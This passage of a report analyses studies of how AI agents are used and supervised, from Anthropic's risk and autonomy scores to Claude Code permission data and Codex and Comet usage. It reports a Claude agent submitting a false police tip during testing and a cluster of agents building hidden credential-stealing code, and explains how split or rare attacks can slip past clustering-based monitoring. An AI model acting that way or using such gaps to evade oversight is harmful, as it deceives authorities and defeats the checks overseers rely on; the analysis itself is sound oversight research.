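About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. Whether that is reassuring depends partly on how many of them a person was watching. The headline percentages don't show how many, because the roughly 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement could include all of the irreversible ones or none. Someone deciding where to add approval steps would need to combine the two labels to find the share of irreversible actions that nobody approved.

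Software work may also lower the average rate of irreversible calls, because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, which makes many edits easy to undo. The rate in other fields could be as high as about 1.6%, twice the headline figure, if every irreversible call in the sample came from those fields.

Labelling errors could make the 0.8% figure too high or too low. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, language models labelled some reversible actions as destructive, and if Claude made the same mistake, the true share would be lower. But a labeller could also miss irreversible effects that leave the data unchanged. For example, showing a patient's record to the wrong person doesn't change the hospital's database, so it may look reversible, but the disclosure can't be undone.

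Stanford researchers later used the same tool to look for consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic reports that they found people delegated such tasks to Claude in more than half of the chat conversations they studied. This doesn't conflict with the 0.8% figure, which counts single actions that appeared impossible to undo. A conversation about a legal dispute can be consequential even if Claude only gives advice.

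### What the risk and autonomy scores measure

A risk score of 1 means there would be no consequences if the action went wrong, and a score of 10 means there could be substantial harm. Autonomy scores range from low, where the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, to high, where it is operating independently. Anthropic chose not to set fixed criteria for the levels in between and relied on Claude's general judgement, so that the scores could reflect considerations its researchers hadn't anticipated. As a result, the scores work better for comparing actions than for judging any one action on its own.

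Anthropic then averaged the risk and autonomy scores within each cluster. It published the following examples because their average risk or autonomy was high, so they are not typical of agent use.

| What the agents do | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Build hidden code that steals access keys, disguised as ordinary software features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Move sodium metal and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
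| Retrieve patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Respond to fire emergencies and give safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Install bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Simulate attacks that steal credentials and gain extra privileges | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Monitor email and alert staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
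| Check that computer systems are running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Autonomy and risk are different. An agent that monitors email can run all day without instructions, but it only alerts people, who decide what to do. The worst likely outcome is that it misses an urgent message. An agent that retrieves medical records acts only when someone asks, yet one mistake can expose a patient's diagnosis to a stranger.

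The medical example also shows an advantage of having a model judge each call in context. Claude gave retrieving medical records an average risk score twice that of cryptocurrency trading, presumably because of what the data contained. Sorting tools by type would have put record retrieval in the mildest class, because it only reads data.

### Is 2.2 a believable score for autonomous trading?

The cryptocurrency cluster's average risk is only half a point higher than that of sending meeting reminders. This seems odd, because an agent that controls a trading account could lose everything in it, and other traders don't have to reverse a bad purchase.

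The average may be low because most of a trading agent's calls are harmless. If an agent makes 17 calls that check prices and score 1, and three that place orders and score 9, its average is 2.2. An agent whose calls all scored 2 or 3 could have the same average, so readers can't tell the two apart from the published figure.

The average still limits how many calls can have high scores. Because no call can score below 1, the share of calls that score *s* or more can't be higher than (average − 1) / (*s* − 1). With an average of 2.2, up to 20% of the calls could score 7 or more, and up to 13% could score 10. If the clustering step separated orders from price checks, a cluster would be less likely to mix low and high scores in this way, but Anthropic published only the averages.

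The trades Claude ordered may also have been simulated. Anthropic says it can't tell whether anyone executed them. Many programmers first test trading software with imaginary money, and a low score would be right for those calls. Other agents may have traded small sums of real money. Claude may also have underrated the danger.

The scale from 1 to 10 compresses large differences. Its highest score is only ten times its lowest, but in the earlier worked example, an error on a production system cost 20,000 times as much as an error in an email. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, although the second may represent a far larger increase in harm. Multiplying the number of trades by 2.2 would therefore not give even a rough estimate of expected losses.

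The score plausibly summarizes Claude's opinion of many separate calls, most of which may have been routine or simulated. It is a poor guide to whether someone should let an agent trade their savings unattended, because that decision depends more on the most the agent could lose than on the average of its calls.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a 1–10 impact score that comes closer to answering that question. It measures the most financial or operational harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. The head of the business line responsible for the agent assigns the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. An agent with access to a large trading account could score near the top even if it spent nearly all its time checking prices. The framework also scores the tools available to an agent, weighted by severity, rather than the calls it makes, so it accounts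 for what the agent could do as well as what it does.

This approach requires someone who knows the deployment, so it is impractical for a million calls from other companies' agents. Using a maximum also ignores how often things go wrong, and a manager who wants a project approved has a reason to choose a low number. Claude's scores are better for spotting patterns across many customers, while the impact score is better for deciding on controls for a particular agent.

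The autonomy scale has a similar weakness. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Readers can't tell from the trading cluster's 7.7 on Anthropic's scale whether users approved the orders or only watched them go through. With real money involved, that could be the most important fact about the deployment.

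### Where rare, severe uses drop out

The minimum cluster size is probably the most serious obstacle to finding rare uses. A cluster needs enough customers as well as enough calls, so one customer could make 50,000 calls in an espionage campaign without producing a published cluster. The tool might drop those calls from the map of clusters or merge them with legitimate security testing, where averaging would hide their high scores. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis will not show tasks that only a few customers perform.

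The filter protects privacy, since a cluster based on one hospital's agent could expose that hospital's business or its patients. Privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies. The higher minimum will make unusual deployments even harder for the public to see. Anthropic says its enforcement staff can use suspicious clusters to find individual accounts and review them under strict access controls, so the company may know about activity that is missing from the published clusters.

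Random sampling can miss a rare operation before clustering begins. Suppose Anthropic drew its sample from 10 billion calls, a total invented for this example. A break-in that took 30 calls would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing in the sample at all. A coding job with 3,000 calls would have about a 26% chance, even though the break-in could do far more damage.

Looking at calls separately can also hide attacks. Claude's input includes the conversation that led up to each call, so a request to copy a database may look suspicious if the same conversation includes a break-in. But Anthropic can't reliably join API requests into sessions, so if an attacker divides the break-in among several agents, each agent's records could look routine.

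In 2024 Anthropic used the tool on chat conversations to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but similar prompts across the accounts exposed the network. Clustering can reveal coordinated misuse when many accounts behave alike, but it is less likely to detect an operation that gives each agent a different job.

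Overestimating human involvement in a severe action hides the fact that nobody was in a position to stop it. A few hundred mistaken labels may barely change an average over a million calls, but they could make oversight of the 8,000 irreversible calls look much better than it was.

Developers and security researchers often test agents by asking them to steal data or plant malicious code in a controlled environment, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were evaluations of this kind. If so, counting the riskiest calls would overstate how often agents cause real damage. Readers who expect alarming clusters to be tests may also dismiss a real attack.

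An agent can cause harm even during a test. Business Today's *Anthropic restricts Claude web access after model submits fake police tip* reports that a Claude agent submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia Police Department's website during automated testing. Labeling which records come from tests would help researchers, but they would also need to know whether the agent could reach anything outside the test.

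Despite these limits, most of the calls probably were routine, since only very large labelling errors would change that finding. Evidence about the most dangerous uses is much weaker, because such uses may involve few customers, few calls or several requests that nobody can connect. For example, finding no cluster for autonomous espionage is very weak evidence that nobody used an agent for it.

### Whether the picture has changed

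The API data covers late 2025 to early 2026, so the figures are now nearly a year old. Anthropic expected high-risk, highly autonomous agents to become more common and said it would extend the analysis over time to track this. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published a later edition of the API analysis.

The February figures come from a single API sample, so they can't show whether agents have moved into riskier work. Anthropic's later studies didn't add a second one. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and its 2026 programme for outside researchers excluded data from API customers. A fair comparison would need a second API sample with the same questions and the same labelling model, or a check on how the two models' labels differ, because a new version of Claude might score the same action differently.

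## Logs of whole sessions with coding agents

Anthropic runs Claude Code itself, so it can link an agent's requests into turns and sessions, which it can't do for its API customers. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads six files, edits two, runs the tests and then, four minutes in, starts rewriting an unrelated settings file. The programmer presses a key to stop it and types an explanation. Viewed separately, the tool calls are ordinary reads, edits and test runs. A researcher needs the linked session to see how long the agent ran, who stopped it and why.

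Claude Code logs give a narrower view of how people use agents. They cover one product, which people overwhelmingly use for software, where they can run the result and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that people may supervise agents differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### How long agents run

In the February 2026 study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, changed much more. It rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

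Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The new users could explain much of the fall even if nobody changed how they work. If newcomers contribute as many turns as existing users, but no very long ones, the new 99.9th percentile is what used to be the 99.8th. Growth in the autumn would have held the figure down in the same way, so turns among established users may have lengthened by more than the published curve shows.

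Two outside datasets show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis of its customers' Claude Code use, reports a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The gap between 55 and 94 minutes could come from differences in the users and in how turns were timed.

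An agent may do little work during much of a long turn. When Jellyfish Research looked at a small sample of its longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build to finish, and another was running the same check every ten minutes with no output. Turn length may also include time spent waiting for a person to answer a permission prompt. In Anthropic's definition, a turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, with no mention of permission prompts.

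Other changes shorten turns without reducing autonomy. Anthropic offers a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the model spent the whole turn generating text. Agents can also start subagents, helper agents that work in parallel. Three subagents working for 20 minutes each do an hour of work in a 20-minute turn. Baumann and colleagues found at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Turn length could therefore stay the same for a year while agents did far more on their own.

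### Who stops the agent, and why

To find out why turns end, Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 turns that Claude had ended itself. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
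| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Most of these stops and interruptions are ordinary collaboration. Only 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval, and none of the five common reasons listed for interrupting is about preventing damage. Some interruptions meant to prevent damage may be counted among the corrections, or in the 32% that fall outside the five reasons.

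Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but concedes that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The rate of questions doesn't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, because an agent with the same rate could ask about the colour of a button and then delete a folder without asking.

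Anthropic also found that Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. In their data, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Baumann and colleagues seem to count only questions asked through a special tool, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. The disagreement matters because Anthropic cites its result as evidence that agents' questions are an important kind of oversight.

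### Do more interruptions mean closer supervision?

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. A newcomer checks each action before it runs and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and it would explain why both rates go up together.

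The same numbers are also consistent with a less reassuring explanation. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And once users stop checking actions in advance, they have to interrupt the agent to stop mistakes they would have refused at a permission prompt. Suppose the agent takes a wrong direction in 12 turns out of 100. A newcomer refuses seven of them at the prompt and interrupts the other five. An experienced user with no prompts notices and interrupts nine, and misses three. The interruption rate is higher for the experienced user, at 9% instead of 5%, but that user catches fewer mistakes and catches them later.

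The comparison is also between different people. The study covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Anthropic expected interruption rates to level off eventually. In the SWE-chat data they stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, though those figures are grouped by date, not by how experienced each user was. Users pushed back after the agent had stopped on about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. An AI model assigned those labels, and it agreed with human annotators about whether a message was pushback on only 79 of 100 test prompts, so the true rate could be quite different. Even so, pushback would still be more common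 than interruptions unless the error were very large.

Correcting an agent afterwards doesn't help with irreversible mistakes. To show that experienced users monitor agents well enough to prevent those mistakes, researchers would need to know how quickly people interrupted after a mistake and how many mistakes nobody caught. They would also need to compare tasks of equal difficulty with and without auto-approve.

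### Do people use less autonomy than agents can handle?

Anthropic concludes from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people are spending time on supervision that they could safely do without. The argument rests on four observations:

1. The longest turns nearly doubled in about three months.
2. They lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Better models therefore can't be the whole explanation, and people must have been handing longer jobs to models that could already do them.
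3. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People stepped in less and got better results.
4. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

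The smooth curve is weaker evidence of unused ability than it looks. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and people don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, so even a sudden gain in ability could produce a gradual rise. Anthropic also lists improvements to Claude Code as a possible cause. If a better product lets the same model finish longer jobs, some of the growth reflects new ability rather than ability that had gone unused.

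Later data from Jellyfish Research do show a jump. The 99.9th percentile rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, then settled near 90 minutes, within the range of 70 to 100 minutes recorded for Opus 4.6. Perhaps users test a new model's limits and then return to their usual work.

Anthropic released stronger models during the months covered by the staff figures, which could explain both the higher success rate and the fewer interventions. People may have intervened less simply because the models improved, in which case there was little or no unused autonomy. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgment of whether the tasks had succeeded.

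The comparison with METR's figure is the weakest part of the argument, because the two numbers measure different things. METR's "time horizon" is how long a person would take on tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) states that it is not how long an AI can work independently, and adds that AIs are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. If an agent worked eight times as fast as a person (an invented figure), it would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 38 minutes. A 42-minute turn would then already be at the model's limit, leaving no overhang.

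Anthropic acknowledges that the measures are not directly comparable and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across them. But it concludes that together they suggest practice lags behind ability, which isn't really consistent with the footnote.

The five-hour figure is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it timed knew less about each task than someone who does similar work in their job.

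An agent that completes a task half the time is useful if failure means only losing a few minutes and trying again, but it is not ready to work unattended on a company's live systems. METR's tests have no real-world consequences, so they don't measure how much autonomy is safe where mistakes have serious consequences.

The length of a typical turn is even weaker evidence of unused autonomy, because someone who asks for a one-line fix and gets it in 45 seconds hasn't held the agent back by giving it a small task.

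Models have improved a great deal since February, which might strengthen Anthropic's case. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* later gave METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview as roughly 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast and increasingly hard to measure. The longest turns don't seem to have grown nearly as much. In SWE-chat data pooled from January to September, the 99.9th percentile was still under an hour.

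But faster work would produce the same pattern. METR has been studying about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic reports early signs that newer models save users more time. The sample left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it may not represent how companies use Claude Code.

Evidence from real work suggests limits on what people can safely delegate to agents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. In SWE-chat, users saved only 59% of the agents' code to their projects. When agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. These figures don't prove that less supervision caused the extra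 weaknesses, since people may delegate fully on different kinds of project. A single rule about how build scripts refer to outside code also produced a third of all the scanner's findings.

Agents can probably handle more autonomy than people give them. Claude Code used to ask by default before every file edit and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Many of those edits would have been easy to undo. But turn lengths can't show how much more autonomy agents could handle. A better test would be to give people the same tasks with different amounts of supervision and compare the results, including any damage.

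### What people approve, and what they reject

Under the old default, Claude Code was read-only unless the user approved something more, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside survey of deployed agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the figure as 93% in March, so if both figures measure the same thing, the share of refusals more than halved within five months.

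A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people stopped paying attention, because it doesn't show which prompts they refused. If only one prompt in a hundred deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic has more direct evidence of inattention from an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command.

Users rejected plans, the outlines that Claude can present before it changes anything, much more often, at a rate of 39%. SWE-chat shows a similar pattern. Claude presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Some of those interruptions may have been plan rejections.

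People clearly do read some of what agents show them. A plan is in ordinary language, covers a lot of work at once, and comes while it is still easy to change course. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. A plan to "clean up old test data" may look fine and still lead to a deletion command that names the wrong folder. That command appears in the permission prompt, which people tend to approve with little scrutiny.

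Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules equivalent to that in practice. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules, so either about a quarter or about half of active users had effectively switched this check off.

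At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which removes nearly all prompts. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw. People must have looked at a smaller share of all agent actions before they ran than the approval figures suggest, but Anthropic hasn't published that share.

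### What an auto-approve rate means after the default changed

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode an automated check reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, on current versions. Users can still choose manual approval, and a few actions, such as certain dangerous deletions, still bring up a prompt.

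This makes sessions without approvals weaker evidence of trust. In February users had to turn on auto-approve themselves, so the rise from 20% to over 40% was some evidence of growing trust, though Anthropic noted that part of it may have come from people eventually adjusting their settings. Now new users get sessions without routine prompts even if they have never thought about permissions, so if 90% of sessions run that way in 2027, it won't show that trust has doubled.

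A chart like February's might even show the reverse pattern, with people granting agents less freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic left existing users' fixed settings alone, so an experienced user who had chosen manual approval keeps it, while a new user starts in auto mode.

"Auto-approve" now also covers both auto mode, where software can block an action, and bypass mode, where almost nothing does. Grouping them would hide the difference that matters most for risk, and calling both "unsupervised" would be wrong.

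Approval rates will be hard to compare too. People who still use manual mode will increasingly be those who want to check things, and the prompts that remain in auto mode are about unusual actions, so refusals could rise without anyone becoming more careful. It would be more informative to track how many users switch away from the default in each direction, and what share of irreversible actions a person saw before the agent took them.

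### Who makes the decisions, and whose sessions succeed

Permission settings show who could stop an action, but not who decided on it. Anthropic studied who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do, and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed each one to the user or the agent.

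On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This matches how they responded to the prompts, where they argued about plans but approved commands. Agents therefore make most of the choices that tend to cause accidental damage. For example, a person may sensibly decide to remove old records, while the agent decides which command to run and on which database.

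A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. It took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed can therefore count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and each prompt from an expert led to about 12. Much of that gap comes from differences in the tasks and the people. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale came with about 9% more actions. Over four steps, that makes the experts' figure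 about 1.4 times the novices', compared with 2.4 times before the controls.

Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a success as "verified" if Claude judged that the user had got what they wanted and the session contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the request. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, while users at every higher level reached it in 28% to 33%. When something went wrong during a session, experts reached it 15% of the time, against 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these troubled sessions without producing any code, against 5% to 7% for everyone else.

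Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%.

The link between expertise and success may be partly circular. Claude rated expertise from the same transcript that showed how the session turned out, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes smoothly may therefore make its user look more expert. Experienced people may also be more likely to run tests and save their work, which leaves the evidence that "verified" success requires. Anthropic similarly suggests that managers, who had the highest verified success rate of any occupation, may just be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

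None of these measures covers what happens to the code after the session ends. A script that passes its tests and satisfies its user would still count as a success even if it corrupted a customer database a week later. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and configuring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in operating software are more likely to affect people outside the session, so the lack of later follow-up matters more as this share grows.

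## What people hand over to general-purpose and browser agents

Two large studies cover agents that do more than write software. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 as a programming tool. People now also use it for office work. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed the use of Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's built-in agent can click, type and fill in forms on websites. Both studies describe in detail who uses these agents and for what, but neither measures what happens when an agent makes a mistake.

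### Two ways of deciding what counts as agent use

Johnston and colleagues treat all use of Codex as agentic and all use of ChatGPT as conversation, a split they acknowledge is rough. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used a tool. ChatGPT has many more users, so it seems likely that it had more than about 2.8 times as many turns as Codex that week. If it did, most of the turns that used tools took place in ChatGPT. Under a definition of agents based on tool use, the study would leave out much of what OpenAI's agents do.

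The Comet study classifies each query separately. A query counts as agentic if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email or a calendar, through MCP or a similar connection. Searching the web or running code doesn't count, because Yang and colleagues wanted actions that can change something outside the conversation. Even so, an agent that controls a browser often only reads pages. They also excluded the rare queries that triggered more than one browser-control or application call, which probably removed some of the more complicated jobs.

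| | Codex study | Comet study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mainly the months up to 11 June 2026 | 9 July to 22 October 2025 |
| People | Individual customers, staff of client organisations, OpenAI's own staff | Consumers and students, but no business or government accounts |
| Agent use | Anything done in Codex | Controlling the browser or acting in another application |
| Main measures | Active users, output tokens, estimated task length | Queries by topic, task and website |

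In both studies, AI models labelled the requests so that researchers didn't have to read them.

### A small group produces much of the output

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Johnston and colleagues compared three groups, counting everyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days.

| Group | Share of people who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
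|---|---|---|
| Individual customers | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Staff of client organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Outside OpenAI, Codex's share of tokens is much higher than its share of users because the people who adopt it use it heavily and because agents produce a lot of text as they work. The same gap appears within professions. The average engineer at a client organisation produced 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of these engineers' tokens overall. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

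In all three groups, most of the common tasks involved software, including writing code, explaining existing code and keeping systems running. OpenAI's staff also used Codex for research, recruiting, sales and planning. Johnston and colleagues say these staff aren't typical, but present their use of Codex as a view of what agent use may look like once the obstacles are gone. The staff have no usage limits, know the models well and get training. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company effort to spread its use. This shows how quickly habits can change when an employer promotes a tool, but it is weaker evidence about a hospital or a bank, where rules on data and approvals would remain even if the agent were free.

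### How long the task would take a person

Johnston and colleagues also estimated the size of the tasks. They used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate from a sample of conversations how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to complete the requested work without AI. The conversations came from a sample of 0.1% of individual customers, drawn from those who let OpenAI train models on their data.

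The share of these users who made at least one request that would take a person over an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who made at least one that would take a person over eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

These are percentages of users, so they can rise when people make more requests, even if the typical request stays the same. Suppose that one request in 500 is longer than eight hours, and that requests are independent. Someone who makes 10 requests a month has a 2% chance of making at least one that long, and someone who makes 150 has a 26% chance. A fifteenfold increase in requests per person would be enough to explain the whole rise. Use probably didn't grow that much, so people probably began handing over longer tasks, but the twelvefold rise in the share of users overstates how much longer the tasks became.

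The estimates are also imprecise. To check them, Johnston and colleagues had the model estimate times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers, so the model can tell easy problems from hard ones. But contest problems are short and fully specified, so they are a poor test of whether the model can judge if a vague request such as "build me a booking site" would take a day or a month. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the study, advises readers to treat the estimates as "directional rather than exact".

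The model estimated the length of the tasks people requested, whether or not Codex completed them. A user who asked for a complete accounting system and got one that didn't run would count towards the 25.6%. METR's time horizons depend on whether a model completes the task.

The time a task would take a person is a reasonable measure of how much labour people are trying to delegate, but a poor measure of how much harm a mistake could do. Longer tasks do carry some extra risk, because early mistakes have more time to affect later steps. Yet a video game prototype might take a person two weeks, and if the agent gets it wrong, the user loses an afternoon. Changing the bank account that receives a company's payroll takes a minute, and a mistake could send the money to the wrong account. A company that required human review only for tasks of over eight hours would not review that change.

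The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. People hand over the largest piece of work before they have seen the agent do anything, so the start of a conversation is a good time to check what the agent has permission to change.

### Running several agents at once

More than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at the same time at some point in a week. Outside OpenAI, 63.9% of individual customers and 67.4% of organisational users never ran more than one at a time. Among OpenAI's staff, 10.7% never ran more than one, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. These figures are based on each user's peak, and an overlap of just over 30 seconds was enough to count, so they don't show how long people ran several agents together.

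Running time is a better measure of how much work goes unwatched. On 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day by running several agents in parallel. An employee at that level who spent 12 hours a day watching one agent at a time would see about a sixth of the work as it happened and could review the rest only afterwards.

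People are also reusing stored instructions, called skills, for recurring jobs. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. A well-tested skill can make an agent more reliable, but a bad instruction in a shared skill can cause the same mistake for everyone who uses it.

### What people ask a browser agent to do

People used Comet's agent for a much wider mix of everyday tasks. Yang and colleagues sorted the agentic queries of 100,000 users into six main topics:

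| Topic | Share of agentic queries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36% | Editing documents, managing accounts, sorting email |
| Learning and research | 21% | Coursework, summarising sources |
| Media | 16% | Social media, videos, games |
| Shopping | 10% | Comparing products, filling a basket |
| Jobs and careers | 7% | Applications, professional networking |
| Travel | 7% | Searching for flights and hotels |

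Personal use made up 55% of the queries, professional use 30% and educational use 16%. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9.4%, while programming accounted for under 4%. The personal share would probably have been lower if the study had included business accounts.

Roughly one agentic query in a hundred asked the agent to buy, book or trade something. Bookings for transport and lodging, purchases of services, and share trades add up to about 0.75% of all agentic queries, with share trades alone making up about 0.18%. Purchases of goods could add at most another 0.45%, because they made up less than 5% of queries about goods. Among queries about flights and other transport, 93% involved searching and 9.5% involved booking. Sending email appeared in 0.55% of all agentic queries.

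That figure is approximate, because the labels often disagreed with human judgement. On 1,000 queries that people had also labelled, the classifier chose the same subtopic as the human labellers 83% of the time. When it did, it also chose the same task 81% of the time, which implies that both matched for only about 68% of queries. The human labellers disagreed with each other about the topic or subtopic of 370 queries. All 1,000 queries came from a set already screened as harmless, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier labels harmful requests.

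The data also comes from an early agent that could work in only one web environment at a time. Perplexity gave all users a more capable version in November 2025, and people may now trust agents with more purchases than they did when the data was collected.

### The same request with and without an agent

In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, the same group (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared Perplexity's Search, which answers questions, with Computer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. Because people tend to give agents harder work, the group looked for cases in which the same person had sent nearly identical opening requests to both. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for Search. The researchers estimate that Computer cut the time to complete a task by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94%.

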